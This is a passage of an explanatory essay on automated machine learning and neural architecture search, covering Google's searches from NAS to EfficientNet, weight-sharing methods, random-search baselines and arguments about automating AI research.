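# Automated machine learning and neural architecture search as a route to faster AI progress

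## The proposal to replace researchers' work with computation

Automated machine learning (AutoML) is software that makes the design and training choices a machine-learning expert would otherwise make. Neural architecture search (NAS) is the branch of AutoML in which a program proposes, tests and improves designs for neural networks, the kind of system behind modern image recognition, translation and chatbots. *Neural Architecture Search*, a 2023 survey by White, Safari and colleagues, dates the first such programs to the late 1980s. They drew little attention until 2016, when Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google described a large search in a paper.

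Some of the people who built these programs concluded that if a program can find good designs by trial and error, progress in AI depends less on how many researchers a laboratory can hire and more on how much compute it can buy. (Compute is the processing capacity used for training and experiments, measured in arithmetic operations or in GPU-hours, which are hours of work by a graphics processor.) They may be right, but their argument has several steps, and each can fail separately.

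### What there is to choose

Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, defines a neural network in his slides *Deep Learning to Solve Challenging Problems* as a collection of simple trainable mathematical units, organised in layers, that work together on a complicated task. In a network that labels photographs, for example, the input is a list of pixel brightnesses. A unit in the first layer multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through an activation function, a simple nonlinear function such as "keep the total if it is positive, otherwise output zero". With inputs 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and −1, the total is −2, so the unit outputs 0. The next layer does the same with the outputs of the first, and the last layer produces a score for each possible label. Without activation functions, many layers could compute only what a single layer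 can, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

The weights start random. During training, a program feeds the network a batch of labelled photographs, measures how wrong the scores are and changes every weight slightly to reduce the error, then repeats this many thousands of times. The optimizer is the rule that turns each batch's error signal into a change in the weights. Traditionally, people have set nearly everything except the weights.

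A network's architecture is the set of operations it performs and the way they connect. In Synced's *A Conversation With Quoc Le*, a 2018 interview, Le listed the choices involved in designing an image network. Each convolution, an operation that slides a small grid of weights across the picture, needs a grid size, such as 1×1, 3×3 or 5×5. The network may also have pooling layers, which shrink the picture by merging neighbouring values, and skip connections, which carry a layer's output directly to a later layer, for example from layer one to layer ten. The designer must also choose an activation function. The training configuration covers every choice about how the network is trained, such as the optimizer, the learning rate (how far each correction moves the weights), the batch size and the schedule for changing the learning rate. The numeric choices are called hyperparameters.

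These choices took expert labour because no theory can predict how accurate a design will be. Experts have to train each design to find out, which can take hours or days. The choices also interact, so a learning rate that suits one architecture can ruin another. Le described experts assembling existing building blocks, keeping the part that seemed to help and replacing something else, sometimes through hundreds of architectures. Le and Zoph (2017) recall in *Using Machine Learning to Explore Neural Network Architecture* that GoogleNet, one of Google's own hand-built image networks, took many years of experiment and refinement. Experts mostly contribute a sense of which few designs, out of an enormous number, are worth trying.

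### The parts of a search

A program that takes over this work needs three parts. *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), an earlier survey with the same main title as White's, classifies the field by them. The search space is the set of designs the program can propose. The search strategy is the rule for picking the next candidate. It may be reinforcement learning, which makes a choice more likely after it has led to a high score, or evolution, which copies good designs with small random changes. Some strategies use gradient descent, the same step-by-step reduction of error that trains the weights, and the simplest picks designs at random. The third part, evaluation, gives each candidate a score.

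White and colleagues write the task as one problem inside another:

Find the architecture *a* in the space *A* that minimises L_val(w\*(a), a), where w\*(a) is the set of weights *w* that minimises L_train(w, a).

L_train is the error on the training data. L_val is the error on validation data, which the program keeps out of training so that a network cannot score well by memorising. The clause after "where" describes an entire training run. The clause before it defines the goal as the best result over all such runs, so following the definition exactly requires one full training run per candidate.

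There are too many possible networks to try them all. Le and Zoph put the number of candidate ten-layer networks at about 10^10, which is what ten options at each of ten layers would give. At one minute per network, a single machine would need about 19,000 years, and one minute is optimistic. At two hours each, ten thousand machines in parallel would still need more than two centuries. Later search spaces were far larger. White and colleagues count 10^35 architectures in one search space that Google used.

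A search therefore tries only a small fraction of the designs in its space, and it usually judges each one by a proxy run, a short or small training run used to estimate how the design would perform at full size. Whether a clever search strategy helps has to be tested, usually against a random-search baseline, which is the best result from designs drawn at random from the same space using the same amount of compute.

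People can also make the search space smaller. NAS-Bench-101, a standard test space, holds 423,624 architectures, which one machine could get through in under ten months at a minute each. Its designers kept it that small by following a pattern from successful hand-built networks and fixing almost everything except a cell of seven nodes, with three possible operations at each. According to White and colleagues, the more hand-picked decisions a space contains, the more easily a program finds a good design in it, but the less likely it is to find a new kind of design. People who design such a space are therefore still supplying some of the expertise that the search is meant to replace.

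### Dean's formula and its two readings

Le told Synced that the plan to automate network design on a large scale began at a lunch with Dean in 2014. Dean remarked that deep-learning researchers were spending much of their time tuning architectures and hyperparameters, and they both thought there must be a way to automate it. Around 2016, Le estimated how much computation this would take. A human expert might need to train about a hundred networks to find a good one. A program without the expert's intuition might be 10 to 100 times slower, so it would have to train 1,000 to 10,000 networks, and Google had the hardware for that. Le would have counted 80 percent of human performance as a success. Google's searches for image-recognition networks from 2016 to 2019 grew out of this estimate.

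Dean gave the idea its best-known form in a talk at the ScaledML conference in 2018. In the slides, *Systems and Machine Learning*, Dean described current practice as "Solution = ML expertise + data + computation" and asked whether this could become "Solution = data + 100X computation". The factor of 100 is the top of Le's range. Dean also wrote that AutoML can require 5 to 1,000 times as much training compute.

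*Transcript of Jeff Dean at ScaledML 2018* (Hart, 2018) records some of the reasoning. When a person runs fifty experiments, the next ones have to wait until that person has looked at the results and chosen them. A program can use each result immediately to propose the next experiment, and so explore possibilities that people could not explore quickly. Dean said this requires a good metric for something one really cares about.

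The formula can be read in two ways, and each needs its own evidence. In the first, search is for organisations that have no machine learning expert. Dean guessed that about 10,000 organisations were using machine learning in real products, while 10 million had data that would justify it, and experts were in short supply. On this reading, a search succeeds if a small firm gets a decent model without hiring an expert.

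The second reading concerns the frontier, the best methods anyone has. Here search has to beat the best researchers' designs and so add to algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in methods that gives the same capability for less compute. Le had this in mind when he predicted to Synced that within a couple of years programs would generate the best networks, at least in computer vision. The economics also differ, because a user who searches for a private network pays for the whole search and gets one model, whereas a frontier search can cost a thousand times as much in total and still cost little per user if everyone adopts the result.

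Rachel Thomas, of the teaching organisation fast.ai, attacked the first reading in 2018. She argued mainly that choosing an architecture is a small part of what practitioners do. She had thought of more than thirty steps that a machine-learning project can involve, and she named cleaning the data and training the models as two of the most time-consuming. She also saw no evidence that every new dataset needs its own architecture. She favoured transfer learning instead, in which a user takes a network that someone else has trained on a large dataset and trains it a little further on a small one. This works badly when users search for their own architectures, because a newly found architecture has no trained weights and the user has to train it from scratch. Thomas also pointed out that Google had a financial interest in the idea that computation is the key, and that Dean had recently co-authored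 a search method that needed about a thousand times less computation than the standard one. By the time she gave the keynote *Lessons Learned from Helping 200,000 non-ML experts use ML* to a workshop of AutoML researchers (Thomas 2019), fast.ai had helped those 200,000 people without using any method from the AutoML literature.

There are replies to this. Le thought a user could have both by searching for an architecture on a large dataset, training it there, and then transferring the weights. He expected that within a few years, searching directly on the user's own data would produce better networks. AutoML in the broad sense also covers some of the drudgery Thomas complained of, and White and colleagues include data cleaning in their definition. The search method that needs less computation is as much a reason to run more searches as to buy fewer machines.

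Thomas still looks right on the first reading, because most users today start from a general model that somebody else trained, often adding only a written instruction, and hardly any of them search for an architecture. But her objection hardly weakens the frontier reading, because she granted that search is useful to the few researchers who work on basic architectures and wanted them to publish what they found so that everyone else could reuse it.

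### Research effort and Moore's law

The frontier reading promises faster progress without proportionally more researchers, and other technologies offer little precedent for that. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Bloom and colleagues then measured both factors for a range of technologies. Their leading case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows by around 35 percent a year. They treat that rate as constant from 1971 to 2014, while the research effort behind it rose 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell 18-fold, an average of 6.8 percent a year. At the productivity of 2014, the research effort of 1971 would have produced growth of about 2 percent a year. The 18-fold figure depends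 on whose research spending is counted, and the industry-wide measures range from 8-fold to 26-fold. Research productivity also fell in work on crop yields and medicine.

Bloom and colleagues count "researchers" by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker, so the figure includes equipment. If a laboratory dismissed half its staff and spent the savings on GPUs, its measured research effort would not fall. Their evidence shows that steady progress took ever more resources, and replacing people with machines escapes that trend only if the machines do the same work for less money. Bloom and colleagues also suggest that productivity in semiconductors may have fallen so fast because effort rose so fast, with each advance making the next one harder to find. If so, a program that gets through ideas more quickly will also reach the hard ones sooner.

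Human effort in AI research was growing quickly while Google ran its first searches. Dean (2019), in *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture*, reports more than 32 times as many machine-learning papers in 2018 as in 2009. The number of papers is only a rough measure of the number of researchers, but a fixed number of researchers is unlikely to have produced the progress of those years.

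### Drexler's piecemeal version

Eric Drexler (2019) turned the proposal into a forecast in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He assumed that advances in AI will let people automate and speed up all human tasks, bit by bit. Since the AI research tasks that nobody has automated yet are human tasks, he concluded that these advances will let people automate and speed up all the tasks of AI research. His slides from January 2019, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, give a shorter version, in which research and development is "a bunch of tasks to automate".

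In 1966 I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", and later writers mostly imagined a single agent that rewrites itself. Drexler thought no such agent was necessary, because AI research consists of loosely coupled jobs, such as developing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for architectures and designing chips, and none of them requires universal competence. Separate tools can do these jobs, and the resulting technology goes into better tools. Architecture search was one of his examples of automation already under way. In *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, Schmidhuber (2026) traces the history of self-modifying programs to his thesis of that year and counts them as much more than the adjustment of hyperparameters.

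The three steps are valid, but the argument depends almost entirely on the first, and the steps don't show how much faster progress would be. If architecture design takes up a tenth of a project's time, automating it completely shortens the project by a tenth. Drexler allowed for this. In 2019 he expected defining search spaces and making fundamental innovations to depend on human insight "for some time to come", though he thought that even narrow automation could greatly speed up the testing of people's ideas. In a later essay, *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, he granted that easing a single bottleneck brings only incremental change, while removing all of them would be revolutionary.

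The later essay adds language models to the list of tools. A language-model agent writes code, runs experiments and acts on the results over many steps. This matters to the argument because such an agent can in principle try any change that can be written in code, whereas an ordinary architecture search can try only what its designers put into the search space.

### The five premises

Automated search can speed up AI progress without proportionally more researchers only if five conditions all hold. If one fails, people have to supply what is missing, or progress slows.

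1. People can write the design choices that matter as a search space. Le admitted to Synced that his team still had to design the space, because their compute did not stretch to searching everything, and that prior knowledge went into it. If the important advances lie outside any space that someone thought to define, search will only polish existing designs.

2. A cheap automatic score ranks candidates well. This is Dean's condition about the metric. The score can be inexact so long as it puts better designs ahead of worse ones, but a program that tries thousands of candidates is also likely to turn up the ones that score well through some flaw in the measure.

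3. What wins in proxy runs wins at full size. Nobody can afford to train thousands of candidates at the scale of a frontier model. The design that learns fastest in the first hour of a small run may have no advantage in a run that lasts a month, and the cheaper the proxy, the greater the doubt.

4. Gains continue after the search has taken the easy ones. A program that improves a neglected design by 10 percent in a week may find very little in the second week. The record of Moore's law suggests that later gains cost more, whoever or whatever is looking for them.

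5. A laboratory can get the hardware for less than the cost of the researchers it replaces. Dean notes that AutoML often means running many automated experiments, each of which may take a significant amount of computation. His formula removes the expert's salary and multiplies the computing bill by a hundred, which is a good bargain only when the original bill was small.

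## Google's searches for image-recognition networks, 2016 to 2019

Zoph and Le (2016) ran the first large search, described in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 12,800 networks, more than the 10,000 at the top of Le's estimate, to find one that could compete with the best human designs on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny colour pictures in ten classes. By 2019, other searches had found better networks, some using thousands of times less computation.

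### A controller that writes architectures

A list of numbers can describe a simple image network. For each convolutional layer, Zoph and Le's program chose the height and width of the filters (grids of weights), each from 1, 3, 5 or 7, and the number of filters, from 24, 36, 48 or 64. These choices allow 64 possible layers and about 10^27 possible fifteen-layer networks, even without skip connections.

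The list is generated by a second neural network, the controller. It is a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and carries information forward. At each step, the controller assigns a probability to every allowed value, and the program draws one value according to those probabilities and feeds it into the next step. For skip connections, the controller assigns each earlier layer a probability of feeding into the current one.

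The program then builds the network on the list and trains it from random weights, going through 45,000 pictures fifty times. It measures accuracy on 5,000 other pictures, and the reward is the cube of the best accuracy from the last five passes. Cubing widens the differences between high accuracies. For example, accuracies of 0.90 and 0.95 are 0.05 apart, but their cubes, 0.73 and 0.86, are 0.13 apart.

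Ordinary gradient descent cannot use this reward to improve the controller, because a filter size jumps from 3 to 5 with nothing in between, so the accuracy has no slope to follow. Zoph and Le used a policy gradient, a method from reinforcement learning that needs only the rewards and the controller's own probabilities:

∇J(θ) ≈ (1/m) Σₖ Σₜ ∇ log P(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁; θ) · (Rₖ − b)

θ stands for the controller's weights, and J(θ) is the average reward of the networks it would propose with those weights. ∇J(θ) is the direction of change in the weights that raises J fastest. The first sum runs over the m networks in a batch, numbered k, and the second over the choices on each network's list, numbered t. The choice at position t is aₜ, and P is the probability the controller gave that choice, given the earlier ones. Rₖ is the reward of network k. The baseline b is a running average of earlier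 networks' scores, and subtracting it from Rₖ makes the estimate less noisy without biasing it.

Suppose b is 0.70. If a network's reward is 0.73, the bracket is +0.03, and the update makes every choice on its list slightly more probable. If the reward is 0.60, the bracket is −0.10, and every choice becomes less probable. The reward does not show which choices were responsible for the result, so a bad filter size in a good network also becomes more probable. Only averaging over many networks separates the good choices from the bad, which helps explain why the search needed thousands of them. A hundred copies of the controller each trained eight networks at a time, so the search used 800 GPUs at once.

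### What the first search found

When the search chose only filters and skip connections, it found a fifteen-layer network with a test error of 5.50 percent. When Zoph and Le let the controller choose strides as well (how far the filter moves at each step), the search space grew and the error rose to 6.01 percent. For their best version, they placed two pooling layers themselves and made each of the thirteen searched layers a block of three layers. This 39-layer network had an error of 4.47 percent. They then added 40 filters to every layer by hand, which cut the error to 3.65 percent.

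The best human design of the time was DenseNet, in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier ones. One version had an error of 3.74 percent, and a newer one, which used 1×1 convolutions to save parameters (trainable weights), had an error of 3.46 percent. The network found by the search narrowly beat the older version only after a person widened it, and it lost to the newer one. This result was still better than the 80 percent of human performance that Le would have accepted.

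The second test was Penn Treebank, a small body of English text on which a model has to predict each next word. Results are measured in perplexity. A perplexity of 60 means, roughly, that the model's predictions are as uncertain as an even choice among 60 words. Here the program searched for a recurrent cell, the formula that a recurrent network applies at every word. The best cell reached 62.4, against 66.0 for the best human design. That model had 54 million parameters and the human-designed one had 24 million, but a 25-million-parameter model using the program's cell still scored 64.0. When Zoph and Le put the cell into Google's translation system with little adjustment, translations improved by 0.5 points on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

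The cell was a modest invention. Le and Zoph pointed to one unusual feature, a place where it multiplies two signals together, and noted that human designers had recently suggested a simpler version. Google added the cell to TensorFlow, its machine-learning software, under the name NASCell.

The LSTM, the standard human-designed recurrent cell, dates from 1997, but it soon overtook the searched cell. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) lists the LSTM results, which are from 2017. One group reached 59.5 by searching over the LSTM's hyperparameters. Others reached 57.3 with better regularisation (methods that keep a network from memorising its training data) and 56.0 with a richer output layer. An old architecture with a good training configuration had beaten a new one, though the 59.5 was also a success for a simpler kind of automated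 search.

Zoph and Le did not report how many days the search took, and later accounts disagree. White and colleagues give two weeks on 800 GPUs, and Pham and colleagues give 21 to 28 days. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017) gives 28 days. The search therefore used between 11,200 and 22,400 GPU-days. That paper mistakenly labels the larger number "GPU-hours", since 800 GPUs running for 28 days make about 540,000 GPU-hours.

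### NASNet: searching for a cell

The search took too much computation to run directly on ImageNet, the most important benchmark in computer vision, which has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Zoph and colleagues had noticed that the best hand-built networks repeat the same module many times. They therefore searched on CIFAR-10 for one good module, called a cell, instead of a whole network, and then stacked more copies of it for ImageNet.

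The controller designs two cells. The normal cell keeps the image at the same size, and the reduction cell halves its height and width. Each cell consists of five blocks, and each block requires five choices: two inputs, an operation to apply to each, and a way to combine the results. The controller therefore makes fifty choices for each pair of cells. People decided the rest, including the order of the cells, the number of copies and the number of filters. They also chose the thirteen available operations from those common in the literature.

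The search trained each of 20,000 small networks for twenty passes through the training data, then fully trained the best 250 to choose a winner. It used 500 GPUs for four days, or 2,000 GPU-days, although an appendix to the same paper gives the number of GPUs as 450. The GPUs were also a faster model than those used in 2016.

The winning network, NASNet-A, classified 82.7 percent of ImageNet pictures correctly, counting only its top prediction for each. That was 1.2 percentage points above the best published human design. NASNet-A tied with SENet, a hand-designed network not yet formally published, but needed 24 billion multiply-and-add operations per picture, compared with SENet's 42 billion. A small version for phones scored 74.0 percent, about three points higher than hand-designed networks that used a similar amount of computation.

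This is good evidence that a winner in proxy runs can also win at full size. The cell came out of short runs on pictures 32 pixels wide, and it held up in a much larger network on pictures 331 pixels wide with a hundred times as many classes. But the transfer worked because people had designed the search space for it. (Cells drawn at random from that space came out only a little over one point worse on CIFAR-10, so it is doubtful how much the controller itself contributed.)

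Much of the networks' accuracy also came from training techniques that people devised. Zoph and colleagues developed one while training the networks, a schedule for switching off random paths through a cell, and found that it helped significantly. Another, Cutout, blanks out a random square in each training picture. It cut a small NASNet-A's error on CIFAR-10 from 3.41 to 2.65 percent. The largest NASNet-A, also trained with Cutout, beat the best human design by a much smaller margin, with 2.40 percent error against 2.56.

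### AmoebaNet: evolution that discards the oldest

Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, kept essentially the same search space but replaced the controller with a much simpler program. It starts by training a population of 100 random architectures. It then repeatedly picks 25 of them at random, copies the most accurate one, makes one small random change to the copy, trains the changed copy, adds it to the population, and removes the oldest member. Each change either swaps one operation for another or connects an operation to a different input.

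Evolutionary searches usually remove the worst member of the population. Real and colleagues removed the oldest instead because training is noisy, so two runs of the same architecture can give different accuracies. Under the usual rule, an architecture that scored well once by luck can stay for the whole experiment and fill the population with its descendants. When every member is soon removed, an architecture lasts only if its copies keep scoring well each time the program retrains them. Real and colleagues offered this explanation as a conjecture. Removing the oldest did work better in an artificial problem where noise was the only difficulty.

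The search ran on 450 GPUs for about seven days, or 3,150 GPU-days, and trained 20,000 networks. The best, AmoebaNet-A, scored 82.8 percent on ImageNet, nearly the same as NASNet-A at a similar size. Enlarged to 469 million parameters, it reached 83.9 percent, a record. Real and colleagues also ran evolution and reinforcement learning five times each under identical conditions. Evolution improved faster early on and its networks needed fewer operations, but both methods levelled off at about the same accuracy. That suggests the search space contained few networks that were more accurate, whichever search method was used.

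An earlier experiment best shows how much expertise went into that space. In *Using Evolutionary AutoML to Discover Neural Network Architectures*, Real (2018) recalls starting evolution from a thousand copies of a trivially simple network and letting it run without further expert input. It produced networks comparable to the hand-designed ones of the time. Real notes that the building blocks still included important human inventions such as convolutions. The AmoebaNet team then deliberately added more human knowledge by fixing the large-scale structure, which Real compares to ruling out houses with the wall above the roof. This second experiment produced the records, but it also had more computing power, so comparing the two cannot show how much of the gain came from the added knowledge.

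Real and colleagues made AmoebaNet-D by extending the trend from their evolutionary search by hand and then adjusting the network to train quickly. It won Stanford's DAWNBench competition for the lowest cost of training a network on ImageNet.

### Sharing weights: ENAS

All these searches trained each candidate network for hours, recorded one number and discarded the weights. Pham and colleagues, including Zoph, Le and Dean, set out to keep the weights. Thomas contrasted this method with Dean's formula.

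Their program, ENAS, builds one large network that contains every candidate in the search space. Each possible operation at each position has its own weights, and a candidate is a path through some of these operations. Two candidates that apply a 3×3 convolution at the same position therefore share its weights. The program alternates between two phases. It first trains the shared weights for one pass through the data, using candidates drawn from the controller. It then freezes the weights and updates the controller, with each candidate's accuracy on a single batch of validation images as the reward. Only the winner needs its own training run, from scratch, at the end.

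A search for cells to build an image-recognition network took eleven and a half hours on one GPU. The resulting network had an error rate of 2.89 percent on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.65 percent for NASNet-A. On Penn Treebank, a ten-hour search found a network with a perplexity of 55.8, which matched the best result from a human-designed network.

### Gradient descent over architectures: DARTS

ENAS still needed a controller and trial and error. Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, did without both. (Liu and Yang worked at Carnegie Mellon University and Simonyan at DeepMind, Google's sister company.) They turned the choice between operations into a matter of degree, so that the ordinary method for training weights could make it. Wherever a cell needs an operation, DARTS applies all the candidates at once and mixes their outputs:

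mixed output = Σₒ [exp(αₒ) / Σₚ exp(αₚ)] · o(x)

In this formula, x is the input, o(x) is the output of operation o, and αₒ is a number that controls how much o contributes to the mixture. The fraction turns these numbers into shares that add up to 1, and its denominator sums over all the operations, p. With three operations and α values of 1, 0 and 0, the shares are 58, 21 and 21 percent. A small change in α changes the output slightly, so the validation error now has a slope with respect to the architecture.

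The difficulty is the nested problem from the first section: each set of α values calls for a full training run. DARTS instead approximates the fully trained weights by taking a single training step from the current ones:

w\* ≈ w − ξ ∇L_train(w, α)

where ξ is the size of the step and the gradient is taken over the weights. The program alternates between adjusting α to reduce the validation error and adjusting w to reduce the training error. At the end it keeps the operations with the largest shares, deletes the rest and trains the resulting network afresh.

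Liu and colleagues ran four such searches, each taking a day on one GPU, and kept the best cell. The table compares how much compute the searches used.

| Search | Strategy | GPU-days | CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | reinforcement learning, whole network | 11,200–22,400 | 3.65% |
| NASNet-A | reinforcement learning, cell | about 2,000 | 2.83% |
| AmoebaNet-A | evolution, cell | 3,150 | 3.12% |
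| ENAS | reinforcement learning with shared weights, cell | 0.5 | 2.89% |
| DARTS | gradient descent, cell | 4 | 2.76% |

The four cell networks had three to five million parameters and used Cutout. The table's errors for NASNet-A and AmoebaNet-A come from Liu and colleagues, who trained those cells in their own set-up. The searches used different GPUs, and the compute figures leave out the final training. Even so, the compute needed for a search had fallen by a factor of several hundred or more, with almost no loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10. The loss on ImageNet was slightly larger. At a size suitable for phones, the DARTS cell had an error of 26.7 percent, against 26.0 for NASNet-A and 24.3 for the best AmoebaNet.

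### What the cheap searches gave up

The compute-intensive searches scored each candidate by training it separately. When millions of candidates share weights, a candidate's score also depends on how well those weights happen to suit it.

Zhang, Zhang and Yang (2020), in *How Does Weight Sharing Help in Neural Architecture Search?*, compared the two kinds of score in five search spaces using a rank correlation, which is 1 if both scores put the architectures in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation reached 0.7 in one image space. In the DARTS image space, it was 0.54 after 64 passes of training and fell to about 0.2 with more training. In the space of recurrent cells, it could drop below zero, and picking at random did better. Weight sharing could find designs in the top tenth but had trouble finding the best.

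These errors were systematic. Zhang and colleagues found that large networks trained in different ways produced similar rankings even when the rankings were all wrong, so repeating the search would not help. Shared weights favoured certain operations and bigger models. In one search space, a network's parameter count predicted its accuracy better than any of the weight-sharing scores did. *Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search*, a 2020 study, found that giving any candidate one extra batch at the end of training could move it to the top of the ranking.

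In *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, Zela, Elsken and colleagues (2019) ran DARTS on reduced versions of its original search space, which should have been easier. DARTS filled the cells with skip connections, which do no computing, and the networks performed badly. In another test, they added an operation that replaces its input with random noise, and DARTS selected it for five of the eight operations in a cell.

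The validation error that DARTS was minimising kept falling throughout, so the usual safeguard of stopping when validation results get worse could not help. The trouble came partly from the last step, when the program rounds each mixture to a single operation. Late in the search, the α values often sit in a narrow dip in the error, where rounding them raises the error sharply. Zela and colleagues therefore measured how sharply the error curved and stopped the search when the curvature rose too fast. In the space with the noise operation, this cut the CIFAR-10 error from 6.95 to 4.17 percent.

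Weight sharing did save computation, but it made the scores less reliable, and people had to do extra work to make them usable. Some of this loss of reliability is avoidable. Yu, Ranftl and Salzmann (2021), in *An Analysis of Super-Net Heuristics in Weight-Sharing NAS*, tested fourteen common tricks for training the large shared network and found that several made the ranking of designs worse, while careful hyperparameter settings were key to good results. Zhang and colleagues suggest using shared weights to discard poor designs rather than to pick the best one. Liu and colleagues had already done something similar when they trained each of their four cells separately for a while before choosing among them.

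### EfficientNet: a searched base and a human rule

For *EfficientNet*, the most successful network in this line, Tan and Le (2019) used search only to find a small network, which they then enlarged using a rule they had written themselves.

Their search scored each network m by

accuracy(m) × [operations(m) / T]^−0.07

where T is a target of 400 million operations per picture. Doubling the operations multiplies the score by 2^−0.07, or about 0.95, so a network that costs twice as much has to be about 5 percent more accurate, in relative terms, to come out level. The main building block came from an earlier hand-designed network for phones, and Tan and Le added a component from SENet. The result, EfficientNet-B0, scored 77.1 percent on ImageNet with 5.3 million parameters. ResNet-50, a standard human design, scored 76.0 percent with 26 million.

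An engineer can enlarge a network by adding layers (depth), adding filters to each layer (width) or feeding it larger pictures (resolution). Most people had changed one of these at a time. Tan and Le's rule changes all three together:

depth × 1.2^φ, width × 1.1^φ, resolution × 1.15^φ

The number φ sets how much bigger the network gets. Doubling the depth doubles the computation, but doubling the width or the resolution quadruples it, so raising φ by 1 multiplies the computation by 1.2 × 1.1² × 1.15², or about 1.9. Tan and Le found the three constants by trying combinations on the small network. They wrote that searching around a large model might give better constants but would take too much computation.

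The largest version, B7, reached 84.3 percent accuracy with 66 million parameters, equalling the record held by an enlarged AmoebaNet with 557 million. The mid-sized B4 matched NASNet-A and AmoebaNet-A with less than a quarter of their parameters.

The scaling rule clearly accounts for part of the gain. When Tan and Le enlarged B0 to 1.8 billion operations, it reached 81.1 percent accuracy with the rule, but at most 79.1 percent when enlarged in only one dimension. The rule also improved ResNet-50, but only to 78.8 percent, with nine times the computation of the enlarged B0. Some of the searched base's apparent advantage may come from training, because Tan and Le gave their networks a training configuration made to suit them. They attributed the gains to architecture, scaling and training together.

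### Hand-designed networks catch up

*Revisiting ResNets* (2021) separated these causes. ResNet was designed by people before the searches began. With better training, a new scaling rule and only minor changes to the architecture, a family of ResNets reached about the same ImageNet accuracy as the EfficientNets and ran 1.7 to 2.7 times faster on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. The study concluded that training and scaling may matter more than architecture. The score that guided EfficientNet's search counted operations instead of measuring time on a chip, and the difference in speed suggests that this was a flaw.

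Google released the code for AmoebaNet and EfficientNet, along with trained AmoebaNet weights, and other researchers built on EfficientNet for several years. But the network that surpassed it, the vision transformer, was designed by hand by a Google team, which introduced it in 2020. The vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. After training on hundreds of millions of pictures, it matched or beat the best convolutional networks. It depends on attention, an operation that lets every patch draw information from every other. The thirteen operations available in NASNet's search space included convolutions, pooling and a plain copy of the input, but not attention, so a search in that space could not have produced a vision transformer even with more computing power.

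## Random search as a test of what the search adds

Google's searches produced networks that matched or beat hand-designed ones, but the search strategy may not be the reason. People had chosen the search space and the training configuration, and both affect a network's accuracy. Testing random designs helps to separate the effect of the strategy from the effect of these choices. If designs drawn at random from the same space and trained in the same way do just as well, the strategy added nothing, and the results came from people's choice of space and training configuration.

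*Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (Lindauer and Hutter, 2019) distinguishes two such tests, random sampling and random search. Random sampling returns a single randomly drawn design, so its average result over many draws shows how good a typical design in the space is. Random search draws many designs and keeps the best, using the same amount of compute as the method it is compared with.

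Random search is harder to beat than it sounds. If a fraction p of the designs in a space are good enough, the chance that n random draws include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Sixty random draws have a 95 percent chance of including a design from the top 5 percent, however large the space is. A cleverer strategy is worth using only if the very best designs are much better than the rest of the top 5 percent, or if acceptable designs are rare.

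The first low-compute searches had barely been tested against random search. Pham and colleagues compared ENAS with a single random design, and Liu and colleagues compared DARTS with the best of 8 random designs on Penn Treebank and the best of 24 on CIFAR-10.

### Three studies from 2019

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested two versions of random search in the same search space as DARTS, with about as much compute. The first version uses early stopping. It trains many random designs for one pass through the data, keeps the best quarter, trains those four times as long, and repeats this up to 300 passes. It evaluated more than 300 designs on Penn Treebank and more than 700 on CIFAR-10. The second version shares weights as ENAS does but has no controller. Each batch of training data updates the weights of one randomly drawn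 design. After training, it uses the shared weights to score thousands of random designs.

| Method | Penn Treebank perplexity | CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|
| DARTS, as published | 55.7 | 2.76% |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2.78% |
| Random search with shared weights | 55.5 | 2.85% |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03% |
| Random search in the DARTS paper | 59.4 | 3.29% |

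DARTS seemed to beat random search mostly because its designers had done so little random search. Li and Talwalkar's random search with shared weights beat DARTS on Penn Treebank, but probably by luck, because a second run with different random seeds did worse, with a perplexity of 56.5. On CIFAR-10, with the settings DARTS used, their method averaged an error of 3.45 percent over four trials, against 2.94 percent for four trials of DARTS, so gradient descent was contributing something. Li and Talwalkar then adjusted their method's settings until it caught up, though nobody outside the DARTS team knew how much tuning had gone into DARTS. They also checked twelve papers that had introduced new search methods at leading conferences since 2018, and none came with everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

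Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, used the easier test, random sampling. They ran four methods ten times each: ENAS, DARTS, BayesNAS and NAO, which learns to predict a design's accuracy from its description. They compared each method's average result with the average of single random designs, which require no search. On CIFAR-10, the random designs averaged 96.48 percent accuracy and the four methods between 95.99 and 96.86 percent. On Penn Treebank, where they tested all but BayesNAS, the random designs averaged a validation perplexity of 60.1, slightly worse than ENAS at 59.9 but better than DARTS at 60.6 and NAO at 62.0.

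The two possible explanations are that nearly every design in the space is good and that the programs fail to find the good ones. To test which was right, Yu and colleagues shrank the space of recurrent cells to 32 designs and trained every one. None of the search methods ever found the best design, and DARTS never found one of the top five. So the programs were failing, though the good results from random designs show that good designs were also common in the full-sized spaces.

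Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, widened the comparison to eight methods and five image datasets. For each method, they drew eight random designs from its own search space, ran its search eight times, and trained all the designs with the method's own code. They then calculated

relative improvement = 100 × (searched accuracy − random accuracy) / random accuracy

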